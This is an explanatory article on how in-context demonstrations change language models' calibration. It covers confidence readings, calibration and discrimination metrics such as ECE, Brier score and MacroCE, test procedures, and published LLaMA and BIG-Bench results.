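# How Examples in the Prompt Change a Language Model's Calibration

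## Examples in the prompt and three ways to read a model's confidence

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. People get the model to classify reviews or answer questions by describing the task in its input, the prompt. They often also put a few solved examples before the question. Each example, an input together with its answer, is called a demonstration, and the practice is called few-shot prompting or in-context learning. Demonstrations usually make the answers more accurate. They also change the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, and therefore how confident a user can be in each one.

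Calibration does not always improve when accuracy does. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, with no demonstrations and then with one. On AGNews, which involves sorting news stories by topic, the demonstration raised accuracy from 37% to 83% and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.261 to 0.043. On SST-2, which involves sorting film-review sentences by sentiment, it raised accuracy from 61% to 93% but roughly doubled the gap, from 0.083 to 0.163.

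### One prompt, with no examples and with two

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) named the settings by the number of demonstrations, now usually written k and called the shot number. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds several. For GPT-3, the model introduced in the paper, few-shot typically meant 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in its 2,048-token input.

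A zero-shot prompt for judging film reviews might look like this:

```
Is this review Positive or Negative?
Input: Amazing.
Sentiment:
```

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give a two-shot version:

```
Input: Subpar acting.    Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film.   Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing.          Sentiment:
```

With both prompts, the model continues the text after the last "Sentiment:". The first prompt leaves the form of the answer fairly open, so some of the probability goes to continuations such as "very" or a line break. The second prompt shows that one of two capitalised words comes next, and most of the probability shifts to those words.

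Adding demonstrations to the prompt leaves the model's weights, the numbers set in training, unchanged. Brown and colleagues make this part of their definition of few-shot prompting. The demonstrations are more text for the next-token probabilities to depend on. The zero-shot prompt yields P(y | instruction, x) and the two-shot prompt yields P(y | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x), where x is the review to be classified and y is a label.

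This makes the method sensitive to things that would hardly matter in ordinary training. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the order of four SST-2 demonstrations, the accuracy of a small GPT-3 model ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They also replaced "Amazing." in the two-shot prompt with "N/A", which expresses no sentiment, and GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. So part of any confidence the model shows about "Amazing." doesn't depend on the review.

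### Three readings of confidence

Suppose the model answers "Positive". There are three common ways to estimate how likely that answer is to be right.

| Reading | Text the model continues | Number taken |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level confidence | The prompt, up to the last "Sentiment:" | Probability of "Positive", as a share of the two labels |
| P(True) | The review, the proposed answer "Positive", and a question asking whether it is true or false | Probability of "True", as a share of "True" and "False" |
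| Stated confidence | The prompt, the answer "Positive", and the word "Confidence:" | The figure the model writes, such as 85% |

Token-level confidence uses probabilities the model has already computed. If "Positive" gets 0.60 and "Negative" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, the confidence in "Positive" is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Longer answers need a rule for combining the probabilities of several tokens. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) use the geometric mean, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out the harder problem that these probabilities apply to a particular wording. If a correct claim can be phrased in twenty ways, each phrasing may get a low probability.

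P(True) avoids this by measuring a model's confidence in one given answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with its own answer and offered two options, (A) True and (B) False. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, express this confidence as P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). Kadavath and colleagues found that without demonstrations, P(True) was typically near 50% and poorly matched the actual share of correct answers.

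Stated confidence is the only one of the three that needs no access to the model's probabilities. The model generates it as text, so it can copy a confidence from the examples in the prompt. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 a fixed set of examples that included confidences, it tended to mimic the most recent one.

The same demonstrations can therefore push the three readings in different directions. The two film reviews above show what follows "Sentiment:", but they contain no verdict on a proposed answer and no percentage, so they relate to P(True) and stated confidence only indirectly. To cover those readings too, demonstrations need different contents, such as a question with a proposed answer and the verdict "False".

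Kim and Kang's experiment shows how far the surrounding text alone can change a confidence reading. They had five open models answer questions and state their confidence, then measured the token-level confidence of those same answers after two different texts. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The dependence on preceding text carries over to demonstrations, but the size of the jump may not, because the experiment varied only instructions.

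Changes inside a model can also move its stated confidence independently of its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two linear predictors on a model's internal activations, one for its accuracy and one for its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two predictors relied on nearly perpendicular directions (cosine similarity below 0.04). Adding different multiples of a "confidence" vector to Mistral-7B's activations moved its average stated confidence on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 26% to 98%. The model only rated its confidence in that experiment and did not solve the questions, so a change in accuracy could not explain the shift.

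### Scoring confidence

Whichever reading one takes, the basic requirement is calibration. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state this as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. A finite test set can only approximate it, because few answers share exactly the same confidence. The usual approximation is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n answers into M bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

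$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of answers in bin m. Zero is the best possible value.

The Brier score is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't use bins, and lower scores are better. An answer with confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

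Take ten invented answers to the film-review task, seven of them correct:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Share × gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.14 | 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.32 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 |
| All | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | ECE = 0.21 | Brier = 1.89 / 10 = 0.189 |

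The model's average confidence is 0.81 and its accuracy is 0.70, a difference of 0.11. ECE is larger because it averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so the model's underconfidence at 0.9 doesn't cancel its overconfidence elsewhere.

Log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, summed or averaged over the questions. Papers usually report it with the sign reversed, as negative log likelihood, so that lower is better. If the label the model did not choose gets the remaining probability, the ten answers average 0.54. Negative log likelihood penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer at 0.99 scores 4.6, and the penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 1, whereas the Brier score for a single answer cannot exceed 1.

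Entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible answers, measures how spread out the probabilities are. For two labels it is 0.69 at an even split and 0.33 at 90/10. Its calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so if entropy falls after demonstrations are added, the model has become more confident, but the added confidence may not be justified.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a second model gets the same seven answers right and gives all ten a confidence of 70%. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which three answers to check. Matta and colleagues use this case to argue that calibration cannot be the only criterion. They add that calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. If the same model is tested only on the questions it got wrong, its confidence is still 70% but its accuracy is zero.

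The second model lacks discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The model in the table scores 0.83, while the one that always gives 70% scores 0.5.

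The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.189 and the second 0.210, because the first model's better discrimination outweighs its worse calibration. When all answers in a bin share one confidence, as in the table, the score splits exactly into two parts. One is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.072 for the first model and zero for the second. The other is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) within each confidence level, which gets smaller as the levels better separate right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.117 for the first model and 0.210 for the second.

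The metrics also disagree in real results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) gives scores for a Qwen-7B model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With one prompt, a true/false self-check had a worse ECE than the length-averaged likelihood of the answer (0.252 against 0.166) but a better Brier score (0.253 against 0.268). The disagreement is clearer in Kim and Kang's token-level readings. Average ECE was almost identical after the two texts, 0.309 and 0.308, because confidence was mostly too low after one and too high after the other. But AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, a difference that ECE alone would have missed.

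Which of the three readings scores best has so far depended on the model, the task and the language. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports that on ARC-Challenge the self-check lowered ECE from 0.134 to 0.064 for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, but raised it from 0.119 to 0.272 for Qwen-1.5B. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares stated and token-level confidence on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The two had essentially the same ECE in English, but in the African languages stated confidence was clearly worse, at 0.561 against 0.429 for token-level confidence.

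In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), three examples improved the Brier score of stated confidence for all three models tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, but made it slightly worse for all three on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A result for one reading on one task is therefore weak evidence about another reading or task, and a report of "confidence" is hard to use unless it specifies the reading.

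### Two meanings of "calibration"

Much of the work on few-shot prompting uses "calibration" to mean correcting a prompt's bias toward particular labels. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for an empty input. Their procedure, contextual calibration, rescales the label probabilities so that such an input gives each label the same probability. They report accuracy gains of up to 30 percentage points, and explain in a footnote that their goal is distinct from aligning confidence with accuracy. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between their own work and several earlier papers. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) also describes bias-correction methods as aimed at accuracy.

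Either goal can be met without the other. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 was heavily biased towards "Positive", and that accepting "Positive" only above a probability of 0.68, instead of the usual 0.5, would have made it 94% accurate. Moving the cut-off changes the answers but not the label probabilities, so "bias correction" is a better name for it. Conversely, shrinking all of a model's overconfident probabilities towards 0.5 can repair its ECE without changing any answers. The quickest way to tell which goal a paper with "calibration" in its title addresses is to check whether it reports ECE, a Brier score or a log likelihood, or only accuracy.

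### What the writer of a prompt can choose

The person writing the prompt controls four properties of the demonstrations. The first is how many there are. The second is whether their labels are correct, and sets put together in a hurry or labelled by another model often contain mistakes. The third is whether each answer comes with a confidence, such as the "Confidence: 59%" lines that Lin and colleagues used. The fourth is how closely the demonstrations resemble the test questions. Dhar and colleagues compare demonstrations drawn at random with ones selected for their similarity to the test question.

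## How to test what a set of examples does to calibration

A usable test of any of these choices needs many sets of examples and several scores. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that just reordering the examples can change accuracy greatly, so comparing one prompt with examples to one without can make almost any choice look good or bad.

### The procedure

1. Fix the test questions. Use the same ones at every k, including zero, and keep them out of the pool that supplies the demonstrations. Keep the instruction and the answer format the same too.
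2. For each k above zero, draw many demonstration sets.
3. Run every test question with every set. Save the answer, whether it was correct, and the confidence.
4. For each set separately, compute accuracy, mean confidence, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC.
5. Report the average of each score across sets, and its spread.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. It measures only accuracy, but its design would also work well for testing calibration. For each task and each k from 1 to 32, the study draws ten sets of examples in advance and uses the same ten for every question. Where possible, each set has equal numbers of each label, so that a gain cannot come from a change in label balance. The study reports the mean and standard deviation across the ten sets. The model gives only one sampled answer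 per question and set, so the standard deviation also includes some randomness from sampling.

Lin and colleagues instead drew new examples for every question, because a fixed set led GPT-3 to copy the most recent confidence. This averages out differences between sets, but also hides them. Suppose the model always gives 80% confidence, and is right 70% of the time with half of the sets and 90% of the time with the other half. Pooled, its answers are right 80% of the time and ECE is zero, although each set has an ECE of 0.10. Someone using one fixed prompt will get one of those sets, so step 4 computes the scores within each set. If the finished system will look up new examples for each question, redrawing them in the test matches its use better.

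The standard deviation across sets describes how much sets differ from one another, which is what matters to someone who will use only one. The standard error describes the uncertainty in the average, and it is smaller. If ECE has a standard deviation of 0.06 across ten sets, the standard error of the average is 0.06 / √10 = 0.019. Dhar and colleagues ran their open models with ten random seeds and 300 questions per seed, and reported standard errors. They also built a separate prompt for each question, so the variation between their seeds does not measure how much one fixed set differs from another.

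### Separating the answers from the confidence

If ECE changes when examples are present, the examples may have changed the answers, the confidence, or both. The tester can separate these effects with a two-by-two design, collecting one set of answers with the examples in the prompt and one without, then obtaining the model's confidence in each set both with and without them. Each cell gives the mean confidence and its difference from accuracy, in percentage points. The figures are invented.

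| | Confidence obtained without examples | Confidence obtained with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given without examples (60% correct) | 65% (+5) | 75% (+15) |
| Answers given with examples (80% correct) | 65% (−15) | 85% (+5) |

An ordinary before-and-after comparison uses only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The examples raised both accuracy and confidence by 20 points between those cells, so confidence is 5 points too high in each and calibration seems unchanged. The top row shows that the examples also made the model 10 points more confident in its old answers, which were no more accurate than before. Confidence in the new answers rose by 20 points, so a single figure for "the effect on confidence" would be misleading.

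To fill the other two cells for token-level confidence, the tester reads the probability of the given answer after each prompt, even if a different label is now more likely. For P(True) or stated confidence, the tester inserts the given answer into the follow-up prompt, once with the demonstrations before it and once without.

The few-shot experiment by Lin and colleagues belongs in the top row. They kept GPT-3's zero-shot answers to arithmetic questions fixed and varied the number of examples before the request for a confidence from 1 to 50. Accuracy could not change, so any change in the Brier score had to come from the confidence. This suited their aim of improving the model's confidence in its answers rather than the answers themselves. But the design cannot show what happens in the usual case, where a user puts examples before the question and accepts whatever answer follows.

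### Every smaller k from one pass

With 300 questions, ten sets and six values of k, the full procedure takes 18,000 prompts. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) describes a method that uses much less compute to show how token-level confidence changes with k.

When a language model processes a prompt, it computes a prediction for the next token at every position, including positions inside the demonstrations. Just before the label of the third demonstration, the preceding text contains two complete demonstrations and a third input. The probabilities at that point are therefore a two-shot prediction. A single pass over N demonstrations gives

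$$P(y_{k+1}\mid x_1,y_1,\ldots,x_k,y_k,x_{k+1}),\qquad k=0,1,\ldots,N-1,$$

and the test question at the end supplies the prediction for k = N. Each prediction depends on the true labels of the earlier demonstrations, as in an ordinary few-shot prompt, and not on the model's own guesses. The tester rescales the probabilities over the labels as usual.

If a label has several tokens, Kossen and colleagues use only the first, which works as long as no two labels start with the same token. They tested this shortcut with "subjective", which LLaMA-7B splits into "subject" and "ive". Once the label had appeared in the prompt, the model gave "ive" a probability of 0.9998 after "subject", so almost all of the uncertainty was in the first token.

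This saving means that the questions are no longer the same at every k. The two-shot prediction is about the third demonstration and the five-shot prediction is about the sixth, which may be harder. Kossen and colleagues average over 500 random sets, so that the questions are equally hard on average at each position. That leaves 500 predictions for each k, which is enough for the accuracy, log likelihood and entropy that they report but rather few for ECE. Pooling predictions from different positions helps less than adding the same number of independent predictions would, because predictions within one prompt are correlated, as Dhar and colleagues point out.

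The method also needs the model's probabilities for tokens inside the prompt, and many commercial services expose few of them. With ordinary demonstrations, it gives only token-level confidence. It also doesn't suit examples chosen for their similarity to the final question, because the earlier demonstrations weren't chosen to help with one another. It is mainly useful for finding values of k where something changes, which the full procedure can then test. Measuring accuracy alone could miss them, because Kossen and colleagues often saw large changes in confidence while accuracy barely changed.

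### Which way the error points

ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. *Overconfidence is Key* (2024) introduces the Net Calibration Error for the same purpose, but a positive value of that score means underconfidence.

A signed score has the opposite weakness, since overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another. Together with ECE, however, mean confidence minus accuracy gives the full split. Let O be the part of ECE from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and U the part from bins where it falls short. Then

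$$\mathrm{ECE}=O+U,\qquad \text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}=O-U.$$

Adding the two equations and halving gives O, and subtracting them and halving gives U. The ten film-review answers in the previous section had an ECE of 0.21 and a mean confidence 0.11 above accuracy, so O is 0.16 and U is 0.05. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that the true calibration error, which ECE approximates, also splits exactly into these two parts, and they estimate each part without using bins.

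Many papers give accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence. Even so, accuracy limits how much of the ECE can be overconfidence. No confidence can exceed 1, so in an overconfident bin the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most 1 − accuracy, which is the share of wrong answers in that bin. Weighting by bin size and summing gives

$$O\;\le\;\sum_{m\,:\,\mathrm{conf}>\mathrm{acc}}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\;\le\;1-\text{accuracy}.$$

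The middle expression is the share of all answers that are both wrong and in an overconfident bin, so it cannot exceed the error rate. Overconfidence can therefore contribute at most that much to the ECE, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

This changes how one should read the SST-2 result from Zhang and colleagues, in which one example raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy but roughly doubled its ECE:

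- Accuracy was 0.930, so the error rate was 0.070 and O was at most 0.070.
- ECE was 0.163, so U was at least 0.163 − 0.070 = 0.093.
- O − U was therefore at most 0.070 − 0.093 = −0.023, and mean confidence was at most 0.930 − 0.023 = 0.907.

So the model was underconfident overall with one example. Treating the higher ECE as a sign of overconfidence and lowering every confidence would probably have made calibration worse. For the zero-shot prompt, the error rate was 39% and ECE was only 0.083, so under the bound, overconfidence could account for all of that ECE or none of it.

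The argument also holds for scores averaged over several demonstration sets, because averaging preserves each inequality. But it applies to the measured ECE, some of which can be due to chance.

### Low scores that mean little, and high ones that come from chance

A low ECE without examples can be a poor baseline, because a model that barely beats guessing can still have one. Suppose a model is right 52% of the time on a two-label task and gives every answer 55% confidence. Its ECE is 0.03. With examples, it is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 82% confidence. Its ECE rises to 0.08, but its Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.10. The examples made the model far more useful, but comparing ECE alone would make them look harmful. LLaMA-30B's 61% accuracy on SST-2 without examples is also not much above guessing.

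The tester should also rescale the labels' token probabilities so they sum to one under both prompts. Otherwise, confidence will rise merely because the examples show the answer format.

Small test sets inflate measured ECE. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and scored it repeatedly on 200 answers sorted into 15 bins of equal width. The true calibration error was zero, but the measured ECE was systematically large. Accuracy in a small bin differs from confidence by chance, and these differences don't cancel because ECE uses their absolute values. For a perfectly calibrated model, a bin of ten answers at 80% confidence has an expected gap between accuracy and confidence of about 0.10. With a hundred answers, the expected gap is about 0.03.

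Two prompts with the same true calibration error can have different measured ECEs, even when they are tested on the same questions with the same bins. Chance differences between accuracy and confidence are larger when confidence is near 50% than when it is near 100%, and adding examples often moves confidence from one range to the other.

The choice of bins also matters. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that contain equal numbers of answers than with bins of equal width. *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022), a study of question answering, found little difference between the two. Dhar and colleagues use smooth ECE, which replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences.

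Simulation can check any of these versions. The simulation keeps the model's confidences, generates random outcomes in which each answer is correct with probability equal to its confidence, and computes ECE. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test. If the model's actual ECE falls within that range, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

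### Confident errors and MacroCE

Averages over all answers can also hide errors made with high confidence. The problem grows as examples improve accuracy, because wrong answers then make up less of the average. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 97% confidence each and gets 950 right. Its ECE is 0.02 and its Brier score is 0.048, both very good, even though it was 97% confident in each of its 50 wrong answers.

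Si and colleagues propose the macro-averaged calibration error, or MacroCE, to expose such cases. It averages the error separately over correct and wrong answers, then gives the two averages equal weight:

$$\mathrm{MacroCE}=\frac12\left[\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}(1-p_i)+\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}p_i\right]$$

Here p_i is the confidence in answer i, and n_c and n_w are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. The best score is zero, which requires full confidence in every correct answer and none in any wrong one. The model with 50 confident mistakes scores (0.03 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.50. The ten film-review answers score 0.445.

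Despite its name, MacroCE mainly measures discrimination. It equals (1 − d)/2, where d is the mean confidence in correct answers minus the mean confidence in wrong ones. Adding five points to every confidence leaves d unchanged, and giving every answer the same confidence makes d zero, so MacroCE is always 0.50 in that case. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Si and colleagues gave every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on separate data. This method had the lowest ECE of all those they compared, 0.020, but its MacroCE was 0.50.

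MacroCE therefore works better alongside ECE than in place of it. It penalizes a model for giving 60% confidence to questions it gets right 60% of the time, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need such mid-range confidences. They also report, in MacroCE's favour, that people were slightly better at judging answers when shown the confidences with the best MacroCE than when shown ones with a much lower ECE. Only five people saw each version, so this is weak evidence.

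Changing the prompt can move ECE and MacroCE in opposite directions. In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 break questions into sub-questions before answering. In one version, ECE fell from 30.3 to 26.0 on a scale of 100, while MacroCE rose from 54.6 to 66.0. Elsewhere the paper reports a MacroCE of 106.3, which the formula above cannot produce. The paper seems to add the two averages without halving the sum, so its MacroCE values can be compared with one another but not with those of Si and colleagues.

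### Checking a published claim

These questions help in judging a claim that examples improve or worsen calibration:

- Which reading of confidence does the paper use, and does it rescale token probabilities over the labels?
- How many demonstration sets did it try at each k, and how much did the scores vary between them?
- Is accuracy without examples clearly better than guessing?
- Does the paper give mean confidence? If not, how does ECE compare with the error rate?
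- Do the Brier score and AUROC agree with the change in ECE?
- Is the change larger than chance would produce with that many answers and those bins?
- Did the examples change the answers, or only the confidence in fixed answers?
- How confident is the model when it is wrong?

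## Choosing the number of examples

Accuracy usually jumps with the first demonstration and then levels off, but calibration changes less regularly. Zhang and colleagues, who report the most detailed measurements, conclude that adding demonstrations tends to make calibration worse at first and then better. Some of their tasks follow that pattern. On others, a single demonstration removes most of the calibration error, or the error is far higher with eight demonstrations than with none.

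### LLaMA from zero to eight examples

Zhang and colleagues tested the 7B, 13B and 30B versions of LLaMA, which are base models that have not been further trained to follow instructions. They used 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 demonstrations, drawn at random from each task's training set. They measured token-level confidence, computed ECE with ten bins, and averaged over ten repeats. These are the 30B results for four of their eight tasks. StrategyQA has true/false questions that require combining several facts, and CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five options.

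| LLaMA-30B | k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy | 61% | 93% | 94% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| SST-2, ECE | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| CommonsenseQA, accuracy | 36% | 59% | 61% | 68% | 64% | 65% |
| CommonsenseQA, ECE | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.290 | 0.253 | 0.283 | 0.289 |
| AGNews, accuracy | 37% | 83% | 82% | 81% | 82% | 86% |
| AGNews, ECE | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
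| StrategyQA, accuracy | 45% | 62% | 65% | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| StrategyQA, ECE | 0.204 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.161 | 0.152 |

SST-2 fits the "worse, then better" pattern well. Its ECE doubles with one demonstration and returns to its starting level at eight, while accuracy rises from 61% to 96%. Calibration on CommonsenseQA worsens and does not recover. On AGNews and StrategyQA, it improves with the first demonstration and changes little after that.

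The first demonstration also raised ECE on the four tasks not in the table. On CB, which asks whether a statement follows from a passage, ECE rose from 0.069 to 0.312 and was still 0.181 with eight demonstrations. The other three tasks were RTE, which is similar to CB, and OpenBookQA and World Tree, two sets of school science questions. Overall, the first demonstration raised ECE on six of the eight tasks. Five of those six have results for eight demonstrations, and only SST-2 had returned to its zero-shot level by then.

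Model size can change how ECE varies with the number of demonstrations. On AGNews, the 7B model's ECE rose from 0.067 to 0.225 at two demonstrations and fell to 0.075 at eight, while the 30B model improved immediately. The difference is mostly in where the models started. Without demonstrations, the 30B model had the lowest accuracy of the three sizes, and its top label received an average probability of 0.214. With four labels, that average would be at least 0.25 if the probabilities had been rescaled to sum to one over the labels. Much of the probability must therefore have gone to words that were not labels, which a single demonstration can fix.

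Further training can reverse the effect of adding examples on calibration. On CB, the ECE of Llama-2-7B rose from 0.125 with no examples to 0.206 with three, while the ECE of its chat version fell from 0.287 to 0.153.

Some of these figures are uncertain. The standard deviation of the CommonsenseQA ECE at eight demonstrations was 0.140, almost half the average. For StrategyQA at eight demonstrations, the paper gives two ECEs, 0.152 and 0.193. An appendix also gives different ECEs for SST-2, 0.339 at one demonstration and 0.287 at eight, with the same accuracies. The paper's breakdown by model size agrees with the table, and the two smaller models show the same late fall on SST-2, so the fall is probably real, though its size is less certain.

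The demonstrations also have to differ from one another. With eight different demonstrations, LLaMA-7B had 95% accuracy and an ECE of 0.064 on SST-2. When Zhang and colleagues instead repeated one demonstration eight times, accuracy was 82% and ECE was 0.111.

### Explanations arrive with the first example

In StrategyQA, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and World Tree, which the paper calls reasoning tasks, each demonstration contained a written explanation before its answer, and the model then wrote an explanation before answering the test question. A zero-shot prompt has no explanation to imitate, so going from zero to one demonstration adds both an example and an explanation. Averaging the 30B results over each group of four tasks shows how much this matters.

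| LLaMA-30B, average of four tasks | k = 0 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, accuracy | 54% | 80% | 84% |
| Text classification, ECE | 0.109 | 0.142 | 0.100 |
| Reasoning with explanations, accuracy | 43% | 58% | 65% |
| Reasoning with explanations, ECE | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.214 |

For text classification, the average follows the "worse, then better" pattern, with modest changes. For the reasoning tasks, ECE doubles at the first step and barely changes with three more demonstrations, although accuracy keeps rising. The explanations are already in the prompt when those three are added, so the doubling may have more to do with the explanations than with the number of examples. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because it has no version of the reasoning tasks without explanations.

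The direction of the error also differs between the two groups. LLaMA-30B was underconfident on SST-2 with one demonstration, as the bound in the previous section showed. Zhang and colleagues found consistent overconfidence on the reasoning tasks with four demonstrations, and nearly all of the 30B model's confidences on CommonsenseQA were above 0.8.

That makes it possible to estimate how confident the model was when it was wrong. In an overconfident bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is largest, for a given confidence in the wrong answers, when every correct answer has a confidence of 1. The whole gap then comes from the wrong answers. If no bin is underconfident, it follows that

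$$\text{mean confidence in wrong answers}\;\ge\;\frac{\mathrm{ECE}}{1-\text{accuracy}}.$$

On CommonsenseQA with four demonstrations, this gives 0.283 / 0.356, or about 0.79. The model was wrong on more than a third of the questions, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was at least 79%. If the model was as consistently overconfident with other numbers of demonstrations, its average confidence in wrong answers was at least 56% with one demonstration and 83% with eight. Zhang and colleagues likewise found, in a sample of 100 reasoning questions, that a growing share of the wrong answers had high confidence as the number of demonstrations increased.

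### The opposite result on BIG-Bench

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was typically good without examples in the prompt and better with five. They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Their prompts listed the options as (A), (B) and so on, and the model answered with a letter.

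There are several possible reasons for the disagreement, and the LLaMA results allow a rough check of each.

Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier result as a monotonic fall in ECE, but it compares only zero examples with five. ECE on BIG-Bench might also have risen at one or two examples and then fallen. That would not be enough to reconcile the results, because LLaMA-30B still had a higher ECE with four examples than with none on six of its eight tasks.

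**Model size.** The largest model in the BIG-Bench study has 52 billion parameters, not far above the 30B LLaMA model. The LLaMA results show little sign that size removes the problem. The first demonstration raised ECE on CB by 0.085 for the 7B model and by 0.243 for the 30B model. Larger models could also be more confident in their mistakes. On a CommonsenseQA question about what you would do if you were curious but blind and paralysed, the 7B, 13B and 30B models all chose wrong options, with confidences of 0.50, 0.87 and 0.97.

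Kadavath and colleagues call it crucial to show the model the options before it chooses, which avoids the problem of one answer having many wordings. The SST-2 prompts did not list the labels, which could have contributed to the underconfidence there. The CommonsenseQA prompts listed lettered options, but ECE was still six times as high with eight demonstrations as with none.

Explanations are the most plausible reason for the disagreement on the four reasoning tasks. In the lettered BIG-Bench format, the answer came directly after the question. In the LLaMA reasoning tasks, it came after an explanation that often pointed to one option. The probability of the letter probably depends heavily on what that explanation concluded, and the model can give a letter a very high probability even when the explanation is wrong. This reason does not apply to CB, RTE or SST-2.

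Calibration can improve across a collection of tasks as a whole but get worse on some of them. Kadavath and colleagues report an exception in which replacing one of the options with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. Five demonstrations did not fix the problem, and twenty did not improve performance either.

A better test would give one model the same multiple-choice questions with and without written explanations, using every number of examples from zero to eight. Until someone runs it, the BIG-Bench result is the better guide for multiple-choice prompts that ask for a letter straight away, and the LLaMA result for prompts whose examples contain explanations.

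### What changes after accuracy levels off

People often choose the number of examples, k, by adding examples until accuracy stops improving, but this can be too early to stop if they plan to use the model's confidence. Kossen and colleagues measured every k from zero to the most that fit in the input. For the open Falcon models, accuracy on SST-2 levelled off quickly, while log likelihood kept improving and entropy kept falling at larger k. They found similar curves for LLaMA and LLaMA-2.

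A model's probabilities can improve while its answers stay the same. If a model is right 96% of the time and gives every answer 85% confidence, its negative log likelihood is 0.232. If more examples raise its confidence to 93% without changing its answers, that falls to 0.176. Something similar may have happened to LLaMA-30B on SST-2, where accuracy hardly changed between three and eight examples but ECE fell by more than a third.

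Log likelihood can rise through better discrimination or better calibration, so the Falcon curves do not show which of the two improved. They do show that predictions got better on average as confidence rose, whereas falling entropy alone would show only that confidence rose.

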